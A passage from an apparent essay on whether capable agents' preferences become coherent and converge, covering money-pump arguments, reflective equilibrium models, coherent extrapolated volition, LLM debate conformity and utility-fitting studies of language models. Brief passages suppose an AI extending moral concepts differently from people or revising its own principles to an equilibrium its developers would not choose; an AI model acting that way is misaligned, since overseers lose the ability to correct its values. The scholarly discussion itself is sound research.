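Wentworth's reply is to decide in advance which resources and outcomes count. Any system is efficient at achieving some made-up goal, but far fewer are efficient with money or energy. Suppose an agent can bet on a coin whose odds it doesn't know. A bet on heads or tails costs $1 and pays $3 if it wins, so the agent gains $2 or loses $1. It can also pass and gain nothing. If it might simply enjoy passing, no choice is a mistake. But suppose that all it wants is the highest average winnings, and let h be the chance of heads. Then

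bet on heads = 3h − 1

bet on tails = 2 − 3h

These add up to 1, so at least one bet is worth 50 cents or more, and no value of h makes passing the best choice. Picking a bet at random also averages 50 cents whichever way the coin lands, so it dominates passing.

The example illustrates a general result. Suppose an agent has a fixed utility function and can choose at random among its policies. If no other policy would do better in every state of the world, then the agent's policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to those states. Similarly, if no other policy would do better by more than some small amount in every state, the agent's policy comes within that amount of the maximum for some assignment of probabilities. This result rules out a good deal of behaviour, but it assumes that the agent already has a utility function, which Thornley disputes.

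Wentworth also argues that consistency matters mainly for agents that care about distant outcomes. If a robot values each twitch for its own sake, one twitch can't undermine another, but a traveller who wants to be in Cardiff by Friday needs her Monday and Tuesday bookings to fit together. Even an agent with distant goals might be powerful because it produces vast resources, and still use them badly. People can test the prediction once they specify what the agent is trying to achieve, by checking whether it could have achieved more with the same resources.

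### How much pressure remains

The case against circular preferences survives these objections. Gustafsson's arguments against loops that contain a strict preference don't assume completeness, and Petersen's rule protects only agents without such loops. An agent with circular preferences could use Thornley's rule to stop paying repeatedly for the same thing, but only by refusing trades it wants to make. Grace's claim that incoherent agents have an incentive to change therefore still applies to agents with circular preferences, at least where the losses are large enough to matter. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity do assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences may escape those arguments too.

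If an agent's preferences contain no such loops, at least one complete and transitive ranking agrees with all the preferences it has, and often several do. The egg's owner, for example, could rank the egg above or below the album. Avoiding losses gives her a reason to keep her preferences compatible with some such ranking, but little reason to settle on one.

Training could still push a short-sighted agent to complete its preferences if it repeatedly presents the agent with the same lopsided set of choices. That pressure should weaken as agents get better at planning and keeping records, because they can then avoid the losses without filling the gaps in their preferences. In this respect, greater capability may make it easier for an agent to keep its preferences incomplete.

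## Does reflection lead different starting points to the same values?

Avoiding losses gives an agent little reason to settle on one consistent set of values rather than another. Reflection might give it more reason, because someone who reflects asks whether their values make sense together and gives up those they can't justify. If this process leads everyone to the same values, capable agents could end up agreeing even if they started with different ones. Michael Smith's claim that fully rational agents would share their desires depends on something like this convergence. Philosophers have studied this kind of reflection mostly as "reflective equilibrium".

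### How reflective equilibrium works

Nelson Goodman introduced the idea of reflective equilibrium in 1955, though not under that name, in a discussion of logic. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Goodman held that people justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it fits the inferences they accept. If the two conflict, people can revise either.

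John Rawls named this method reflective equilibrium and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts with considered judgments, which are moral opinions, about single cases or general matters, that the person formed while calm, reasonably well informed and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that account for these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less convincing, and reaches equilibrium when the principles and judgments all agree.

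Rawls and Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow version of reflective equilibrium from a wide one. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that match their initial judgments and makes only minor corrections. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories on subjects such as psychology, economics or what makes someone the same person over time. Daniels required these theories to have some independent support. Otherwise, someone could base a theory on a moral judgment and then cite the theory as evidence for that judgment. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every relevant principle and argument, which would make wide equilibrium an ideal that people can only approach.

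### A worked example

Suppose Nora accepts three judgments, adapted from a well-known argument by the philosopher Peter Singer:

- She must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins her $100 shoes.
- She may spend $100 on a concert ticket instead of giving it to charity.
- How far away a stranger is makes no difference to whether she must help.

If a $100 donation would save a child's life, these judgments are hard to reconcile. Nora tries the principle that people must save a life whenever they can do so with little sacrifice. It fits her judgments about the pond and about distance but implies that she shouldn't buy the ticket. She finds the principle convincing, so she gives up her judgment about the ticket.

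She then notices that after giving $100 she could give another $100, and that each donation is small on its own. Under her principle, she would have to continue until she had almost nothing left. She is sure that nobody has to do that, so this time she changes the principle so that people must make small sacrifices to save lives only until those sacrifices add up to a large one. Her principle and her remaining judgments are now consistent.

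Tomas starts with the same three judgments, but he can't believe that buying a concert ticket is wrong, so he gives up the judgment about distance. He first adopts the principle that people must save those near them when the cost is small. Then he imagines that an old friend falls ill abroad and needs $100 for medicine. He is sure he must send it, so he revises his principle to cover people who are either nearby or close to him personally. He too has reached an equilibrium, but he and Nora now disagree about whether buying the ticket is wrong and whether distance matters morally.

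A background theory might give Nora or Tomas a reason to reconsider. Suppose they learn that people respond more strongly to a victim they can see than to one they only read about. Nora may take this as a sign that Tomas is mistaking a quirk of attention for a moral principle. But Tomas can reply that his loyalty to his friends also has psychological causes, and that this doesn't make it a mistake.

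### Whether coherence justifies anything

Richard Brandt objected that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief is no evidence that the belief is credible. Fitting such beliefs together may only produce a consistent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgment is that people ought to kill at random. The standard method doesn't exclude that judgment, so it might remain after reflection. The example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who loves suffering raises the same difficulty.

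Singer doubts even widely shared judgments. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain scans have shown more activity in areas linked to emotion when people consider cases like the footbridge. Singer argues that this reaction evolved because our ancestors could kill at close quarters but couldn't kill by means such as diverting a trolley. He doesn't think it matters morally how long a way of killing has existed.

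One reply is that initial judgments deserve a little credit. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, which good reasons can override. This presumption ties a set of beliefs to something outside it. Without that tie, the set could become coherent simply by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. The rule may be sensible for people whose judgments are mostly reasonable, but it gives the random killer's judgment the same initial credit.

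Another reply, from T. M. Scanlon, relies on the wide version. He argues that justification comes from examining and revising judgments, not from simply having them. Singer's theory about evolution can be part of that examination, and anyone it persuades can discard the footbridge judgment. Singer complains that a method that can absorb every objection this way is nearly empty. Scanlon answers that it still rules out declaring a whole class of judgments correct or worthless in advance.

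Some defenders of the method accept that a person who starts with monstrous convictions may keep them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison with a scientist immovably committed to creationism, who reaches unreasonable conclusions while appearing to follow proper procedure. That may be a fair defence of the method as a way for reasonable people to justify their views, but it gives no assurance that reflection would correct an AI whose starting values were very different from ours.

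### More than one equilibrium

Rawls acknowledged that even one person might have several possible equilibria, and that the course of their reflection could determine which one they reached. In an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect.

Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should find where their reasoning diverged and ask whether either of them chose badly there. Nora and Tomas diverged when they first had to give up a judgment. If both still think they chose well, Scanlon would accept that their conflicting views are equally justified. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, adds that people can compare equilibria by scope, simplicity and explanatory power, as scientists compare theories.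 But these qualities can conflict. Nora's principle is simpler in one way because it makes no exception for friends, but she has to say when a series of small sacrifices becomes a large one.

Although defenders of reflective equilibrium can accept several equilibria, since they want to show that reflection justifies beliefs, Smith needs convergence because his account of moral facts depends on it.

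### Turning the method into a calculation

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model that a computer can run. An agent has a set of commitments C, which are sentences it accepts, and a theory T, which is a set of principles. The agent scores each combination by

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

where the three weights add up to 1. Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many implications, and faithfulness is higher when the agent keeps more of its original commitments. The agent finds the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes.

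Their main example has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, an agent that starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7 has two equally good equilibria. In one, it adopts sentence 1 as its principle, keeps 3, 4 and 5, rejects 6 and has no view on 7. In the other, it adopts sentence 2, keeps 5, 6 and 7, rejects 4 and has no view on 3. A random choice along the way determines which equilibrium it reaches. Two copies of the same agent could therefore start with the same five sentences and end up with sentence 5 as the only one of them they both still accept.

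The example also shows that different starting points can lead to the same result. An agent that began with sentences 3, 4 and 5 and another that began with 2, 3, 4 and 5 both ended up with sentence 1 as their principle. The second agent's initial commitments contradicted one another, so it gave up sentence 2. When Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of starting commitments, 95% of the runs reached the highest possible score. In 75% of those runs, the final theory accounted for every commitment and implied nothing else.

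Later simulations with the model tested agreement directly by giving pairs of agents different random commitments about the same seven sentences. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach only one such perfectly matched equilibrium, and the two agents reached the same one 648 times (about 27%). Many of the other pairs moved closer together. Only 7% of pairs began with commitments that could be combined without contradiction, but 31% of the pairs of final positions were compatible. Reflection also reduced the variety of views. In a typical set of runs from every possible starting point, about 870 starting positions led to only 22 final ones. But among those 22, every sentence that some agents accepted was rejected by others.

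In *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium*, Dellsén (2024) describes an agent as being in equilibrium if it accepts exactly what follows from the theory it considers most probable, where each theory must be as comprehensive as possible. Dellsén shows that the accepted claims are then logically consistent and include everything they imply. But suppose one agent gives three complete moral theories probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and another gives them 36%, 39% and 25%. The first agent accepts everything that follows from the first theory, while the second agent does the same with the second theory. Both are consistent, but a difference of four percentage points has led them to different moral outlooks.

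### When separate thinkers agree

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated communities of ten agents that consider cases one at a time. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the victim is nearby and whether helping requires little sacrifice. Each agent has a rule that accepts a central case and any case that differs from it by no more than a set number of features. With four features, a rule that tolerates one difference accepts the central case and four others.

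For some cases, the agent has an intuition that it should accept or reject them. If the intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can change the central case, change the limit, set the intuition aside or come back to the case later. The agents don't communicate, and each is certain to reach its own equilibrium.

Ten agents that started with different rules reached, on average, close to ten different equilibria. Agents that started with the same rule agreed more but still diverged. They diverged more when more cases came with intuitions, because each intuition is another possible conflict and agents can resolve conflicts differently. They came closest to agreement when they shared a starting rule, a usual way of handling conflicts, a ranking of features, the proportion of cases with intuitions and the order in which they considered the cases. Even this didn't guarantee agreement, and Baumgaertner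 and Lassiter consider it implausible that real people would have so much in common.

The design may exaggerate the divergence. The agents can't reverse a decision once they have accepted or rejected a case, so an early choice restricts every later one. Nora and Tomas, by contrast, could reopen their first decision. The agents also gain nothing by choosing a simpler or more general rule, whereas Beisbart's agents are rewarded for this.

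Agents could also talk to each other. *Precedent and Interpersonal Convergence in the Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a conference paper, describes a similar model in which agents take account of one another's decisions, much as judges follow precedents. The more connected the agents were, the more they tended to converge on a single equilibrium, but even connecting all of them didn't guarantee it.

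Agreement on a narrower question may be easier. In his later work, Rawls hoped that people with different religions and moral outlooks could each endorse the same political principles for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. Another set of simulations based on Beisbart's model tested this with four moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception of justice. Simulated citizens ended up accepting the political conception about 75% of the time when all four doctrines implied it, and never when none of the doctrines had any bearing on it. However, the citizens started without any political judgments, so only a doctrine could give them a reason to accept the conception. Real citizens may have political judgments, such as a dislike of arbitrary imprisonment, without having a moral theory.

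*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) criticises the formal models for using highly simplified beliefs and usually leaving out learning, and proposes a coherence-based method for language models instead. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how often real agents would agree. They do show that reflection can make views more alike without making them the same, and that agents with a shared starting point don't always end up agreeing.

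### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. "Extrapolated" refers to working out what those wishes would be, and "coherent" refers to where they would agree. The proposal therefore relies on people's values converging to some extent.

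A simple case is someone who asks for the box on the left because she thinks it contains a diamond. If the AI knows that the diamond is in the box on the right, it can infer that she would ask for that one if she knew too. This approach is much harder to apply to moral views, because the AI would have to predict how Nora and Tomas would each revise their principles after learning far more, and perhaps after discussing them with each other for many years.

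The AI is not supposed to pick a side when people's extrapolated wishes diverge. Yudkowsky wanted it to need more agreement to act than to refrain, and to be cautious when it couldn't predict what people would decide. If half of humanity ended up agreeing with Nora and the other half with Tomas, the AI wouldn't make everyone give to charity. It might still rescue children from ponds, since both halves would want that.

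The proposal therefore doesn't require people to agree about everything. But the less they agree, the less the AI can do, and the proposal fails if they agree about almost nothing important. If the results of reflection depend on where people start, it also matters whose wishes the AI includes. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, an online essay, warns against hoping for universal moral agreement and suggests adapting reflective equilibrium to AI instead.

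Under Yudkowsky's conditions, unlike those in most of the simulations, people would influence one another as they grew up further together. That makes agreement more likely, but they could agree either because they had found better reasons or because some of them had given in.

### Extending human ideas to new cases

AI systems may have to reflect on values even if nobody asks them to work out what humanity would ultimately want. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) compares philosophy to the machine learning problem of handling examples unlike those in the training data. For example, people's intuitions about promises come from dealing with other people, and they don't clearly settle whether an AI's promise binds every copy of that AI. Answering that question requires extending the idea of a promise, and perhaps revising part of it.

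Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. AIs need both the ability and the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the ability by default, so he worries more about the disposition. An AI might understand how people would extend the idea of a promise, yet extend it differently in its own decisions.

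This question matters most if ethics depends partly on human nature. If careful reasoners would all reach the same conclusions, better reasoning should help correct an AI's mistakes. Otherwise, an AI could reason flawlessly from starting points slightly different from people's and reach conclusions that people would reject. Carlsmith thinks developers may need to take special care in this area because moral reasoning is hard to evaluate. He doesn't think the solution is to give AIs values so exactly right that people could trust them to rule the universe.

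Brophy argues that Anthropic's practice of training models with a written constitution resembles reflective equilibrium, since both involve repeatedly comparing principles with particular responses. The main difference is that the constitution stays fixed while the model changes. Brophy recommends revising the principles too when they give bad results. If people make those revisions, the process can stay close to human judgments, but a model that revised its own principles could reach an equilibrium that its developers would not have chosen.

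### Persuasion or conformity among language models

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the dilemmas that had most divided the forum's users. The models could blame the writer, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

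In the parallel format, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdicts and reasons. If they disagreed, they answered again, for up to four rounds. In the sequential format, each model saw the answers given earlier in the same round. The models had instructions to find the correct verdict, and to change their minds if necessary but not just to reach agreement.

In the parallel format, pairs of models agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas and failed to agree within four rounds on 9% to 17%. Claude and Gemini accounted for most of the changes, revising their first verdicts in 28% to 41% of debates, depending on the opponent. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of its debates with Gemini.

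But GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when it answered second. If Claude went first, the two agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered independently. If GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed in the first round only about 40% of the time. To separate the two tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates. It estimates how much the odds of a verdict increase if the model gave that verdict in the previous round, and how much they increase for each other model that has already given it in the current round:

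| Model | Own previous verdict | Another model's verdict in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 times | 9.20 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 times | 1.03 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 times | 5.21 times |

If a model would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing a verdict, seeing one other model choose it first would raise that chance to about 90% for GPT-4.1 and about 51% for Claude.

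Persuasion alone doesn't easily explain GPT-4.1's behavior. It was given its opponent's reasons in both formats, but once it had given a verdict, it rarely changed it in response. Good arguments might have more influence before a model has given a verdict, so some of its early agreement could be persuasion. But if it were mainly weighing reasons, its verdicts shouldn't depend so heavily on who spoke first.

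Claude's changes of verdict look more like persuasion, because it hardly followed other models' verdicts within a round but often changed its own after reading their reasons. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five of 48 values, and the labels showed that Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal freedom after changing their verdicts. In parallel debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached consensus.

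These changes would also appear if a model first gave in and then found reasons for its new verdict. The labels are also imprecise. The overlap between the labelling model's choices and a human judge's was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, not much higher than the 0.4 to 0.5 between debating models that agreed. Showing models verdicts without reasons, and reasons without verdicts, would better distinguish persuasion from conformity.

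Even when a model is really persuaded about one dilemma, the change might not carry over to the next. At the start of its debates, GPT-4.1 found the writer blameless and someone else at fault in 79% to 85% of cases, compared with 51% to 56% for Claude and Gemini. Because GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict in the parallel format, agreement with it usually meant that the other model had changed its own. A group of agents could therefore become more alike simply because one of them rarely changes its verdicts.

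All three models are now outdated, and newer ones that reason before answering may behave differently. The study also made a small comparison by size, using two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version with 8 billion parameters changed its verdict in 45% of debates, more than any other model, yet 28% to 31% of its debates ended without agreement, compared with 8% to 15% for the version with 70 billion. The smaller model often changed its verdict without settling on one its opponent shared.

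## Do more capable models have more consistent preferences?

Omohundro and Yudkowsky predicted that an agent's preferences would become more consistent as it became more capable. This is a separate question from whether models come to agree with each other in debates. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues published the first large study to report such a trend in language models. Later studies support part of their claim but also show that the result depends heavily on the test.

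### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They asked 23 models (18 open and 5 proprietary) to choose between pairs of these outcomes, replying only "A" or "B". They presented every pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

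The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of these pairs. They began with a random selection and fitted utilities to the answers. Then they concentrated on pairs whose fitted utilities were close and on outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons.

An ordinary utility function can't describe a model that picks the kayak seven times out of ten. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, which lets an outcome's utility vary from one choice to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance that it chooses x over y is

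P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while a pet parrot has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root comes to 1 and the means differ by 0.6, so the chance of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If both standard deviations were half as large, it would be Φ(1.2), or about 88%.

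The means rank all the outcomes in a single order. If a language model usually chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, the formula would get at least one of those choices wrong. Its accuracy in predicting choices that were not used to fit it is therefore a test of coherence, and Mazeika and colleagues found that this accuracy rose steadily with scale.

### Cycles, lotteries and open questions

The researchers also drew sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely each model was to prefer them in a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). The probability fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin toss.

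Larger models also chose more decisively, which accounts for some of the fall in cycles. A model that follows its own ranking of three outcomes only 60% of the time produces almost as many cycles as one that chooses at random. At 90%, its answers form a cycle 9% of the time, and at 99%, about 1%. Cycles can therefore almost disappear without any change in the ranking. But a model with firm circular preferences, like the ornament buyer's, would keep producing cycles, so the low figures suggest that such preferences are rare among the outcomes in the study.

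Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility a model gave to a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models. The same was true when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, its utility for a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average for the individual candidates. The match is an empirical result because they derived the utilities from how often a model chose one outcome over another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would guarantee the match, since it uses lotteries to construct the utility scale.

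Another test used open-ended questions instead of a choice between two options. One question asked which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which shows some connection between the utilities and free answers, though the models still often named something else.

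Superficial changes to the wording had little effect on the utilities measured for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers tried translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request and changing the labels on the options.

### What a forced choice conceals

Models had to answer "A" or "B" even when they had no preference. Even leading models sometimes chose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how they express indifference. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging the two orders counts a constant "A" as an even split, and utilities fitted to these averages predicted the models' choices much better.

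The example shows that GPT-4o responds to the amount of money, but it doesn't show that the model is exactly indifferent at $3,000. Thornley's test would add a small sum. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it might have a preferential gap, or it might not respond to small differences. Indifference, a preferential gap and insensitivity to small differences would all produce the same even split. Decisive answers are therefore a poor measure of completeness when the model isn't allowed to be undecided.

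*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on something else. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. An agent with complete preferences can call two options equal, but "it depends" may mean that the model has no preference until someone supplies more detail.

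The format can also create apparent preferences on sensitive subjects. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared answers about the same countries on two rating scales, one with a neutral midpoint and one without. Unequal values for lives appeared on the scale without a midpoint, and the study concludes that such answers come largely from the question format. That conclusion may go too far, because someone who claims to have no favourite but leans the same way whenever pressed has a regular disposition, even if a weak one. But a researcher who reports only the forced answers will make the disposition look stronger than it is.

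Wang and colleagues looked for the same trend in an experiment where models had to start on whatever they picked. The models chose between questions, mostly from Quora, and between professional tasks from a benchmark called GDPval. For the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. For the professional tasks, the trend was weak once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the page. The result for questions is the best recent support for the trend, because it covers newer models and uses a capability index that still distinguishes between them.

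Some of the remaining cycles may come from combining choices based on different rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices reflect several competing rankings, each consistent. Together, these rankings can produce a cycle, as they did for the agent whose ranking of three cities changed every month. A user would still find such a model hard to predict, because they wouldn't know which ranking it was using.

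### Changing one feature at a time

Ajayi and colleagues published a harder test in June 2026. It uses what they call ladders, each made up of seven versions of an outcome from Mazeika and colleagues' collection, with one feature varied step by step. In one example, the original outcome, in which a human is happy for ten minutes, is step 4. Step 1 weakens the feeling to a faint flicker of contentment, and step 7 strengthens it to the most intense happiness of the person's life.

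Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the six new steps of each ladder, and human reviewers found 35 ladders that needed revision. GPT-5.5 then checked all 146 of them. To survive, a ladder had to pass three tests:

- GPT-5.5 chose the better of two steps at least 95% of the time.
- It put all seven steps in exactly the intended order.
- It didn't find strong evidence that several of the steps changed something besides the intended feature.

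One hundred ladders passed, and the researchers compared every step of each one with the same 30 statements, ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves for each of 16 configurations, which are models with reasoning switched on or off. Each curve shows how often the model chose each step, from 1 to 7, over one of the statements. A curve passes if it never falls, a property called strict monotonicity.

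Suppose the rival statement is that one alligator is saved from death, and a model chooses the seven levels of happiness at these rates:

0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90

The curve fails because it drops from 0.60 at step 3 to 0.40 at step 4. This model usually prefers mild happiness to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to ordinary happiness. If it also prefers ordinary happiness to mild happiness, its preferences form a cycle. These figures are invented to illustrate a real comparison. The curve for GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, fell between steps 3 and 4 and again between steps 6 and 7.

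The share of curves that passed ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning, with a mean of 59.5%. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They could tell which outcome was better but didn't apply that ranking consistently when a third outcome was involved.

Six models ran both with and without reasoning. The table gives the share of their curves that never fell, and the share with a statistically clear upward trend:

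| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear rise, reasoning off | Clear rise, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

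Model size predicted consistency poorly. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly higher than the full GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation may make small models more consistent than the models they learn from, but they didn't test this.

Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models far more than the others. Opus 4.6 and Nemotron gained only a few percentage points, and GLM-4.5 lost almost nine. The large benefit may therefore be specific to the GPT-5.4 family.

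### What strict monotonicity rewards

A flat curve passes the test. If a model chose the alligator over every level of happiness, for example, its curve would be zero throughout. A flat curve can be reasonable when the alternative is much better or worse than anything on the ladder, but it gives no evidence that the model responds to the feature.

This matters most for Opus 4.6, which had the highest score and whose average curves were nearly flat. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves passed but only 58.0% showed a clear rise, so at least 22% passed without one. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear rise in all six models. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from models giving the same answer at every step.

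At the other extreme, even a tiny dip makes a curve fail. If a model chooses one step 19 times out of 20 and the next step 18 times, the curve falls, although the model plainly prefers both steps to the rival and has no cycle. A curve also has six chances to fall, so if each step went wrong independently 8% of the time, about 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. Their result is therefore closer to Mazeika and colleagues' low rate of cycles than it first appears.

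Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the complaint about small dips and measured how closely each curve followed its best-fitting one-way trend, which accounted for 93% of the variation on average. They still regard strict monotonicity as the right standard, since a fully coherent agent would pass nearly every time. Strict monotonicity is a fair test of perfect coherence, but a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of a model's preferences are incoherent.

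The base model's 10.1% is harder to interpret because the researchers scored it differently. They used the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, but for the other models they counted replies. Those models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its likeliest answer each time, so they mostly repeated themselves and neighbouring steps often tied, which counts as a pass. Exact probabilities rarely tie, so if they went into the curves directly, even a negligible drop would have counted as a fall. Ajayi and colleagues nevertheless present the low score as strong support for the idea that a base model contains many characters and post-training selects among them. A fair comparison would score both versions of GLM-4.5 in the same way.

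The ladders may also favour Opus 4.6, which helped write them. It identified the feature to vary in each outcome and drafted the six steps around the original, so the intended order may match its own judgments unusually well.

Consistency also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 38% on those about personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data, which would explain why they did worse on contested subjects. However, only four ladders were about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a few awkwardly written steps could account for much of the difference.

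### Why a good fit can fail a new test

A utility function can fit a model's choices well even if the model fails some of the ladder comparisons. In the alligator example, utilities of 0.6 for mild happiness, 0.5 for the alligator and 0.4 for ordinary happiness correctly predict both choices that involve the alligator, and are wrong only about the choice between mild and ordinary happiness. One wrong prediction, or even several hundred, would barely lower the accuracy across 124,750 pairs. The Thurstonian model can also treat some inconsistency as noise by giving an outcome a larger standard deviation.

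The two studies also test different kinds of prediction. Mazeika and colleagues held back some pairs of outcomes, but each outcome in those pairs already had a utility estimated from other comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues tested six new versions of each outcome, and the utilities fitted to the original outcomes didn't constrain how a model would rank the new versions.

Ajayi and colleagues cite a philosophical objection that fitting a utility function to a set of choices shows little, because it can always be done. The objection is weaker when the function predicts choices outside the set. Most possible sets of pairwise choices among even ten outcomes contain a cycle, so a single ranking that predicts unseen comparisons is evidence that the preferences really are ordered. The ladder study also found such order, where knowing the step improved predictions of held-out choices in 95.1% of ladder-model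 combinations. The models generally favoured better outcomes but did not rank every step correctly.

Models' preferences may also be more orderly about quantities than about qualities. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives saved or years of well-being gained, GPT-4o's utilities often lay close to a curve that rose with the logarithm of the quantity. The researchers excluded items that fitted the curve badly, which makes the pattern look neater. Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as gifts of $10 and $50, so their test concentrated on descriptions such as "mild" and "notably strong".

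A model's answers may be consistent and still not guide what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the utility fitting and reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behavior. If a model ranks outcomes consistently in a questionnaire but doesn't work harder for the ones at the top, its ranking is of little use for predicting its actions as an agent.

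### Consistency in moral arguments

A model's explanations of its moral judgments can conflict even if its choices don't. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models can apply a single school of ethics consistently. They wrote four scenarios and nine prompts for each, three in the spirit of each school: deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results; and virtue ethics, which looks at a person's character.

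Three small models answered all 36 prompts. Human annotators and software based on Google's Gemini translated the answers into formal logic. The researchers then looked for contradictions between a model's answers to the same scenario under the same school.

The highest rate of contradiction was 78%, but that is only seven of nine pairs of answers. Those pairs were about a case in which a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. Across the tables for all three schools, the answers contradicted each other in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%.

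Some of these contradictions are doubtful. The deontological prompts about the dying woman differ in more than wording. In one, lying to her breaks a duty to tell the truth, and in another, telling her the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect her. Each then asks whether "this" is right, so a consistent person might answer them differently. In one published contradiction, Llama 3.1 8B's two answers were that the right choice depended on motives and consequences, and that it depended on weighing honesty against harm. Many people would accept both.

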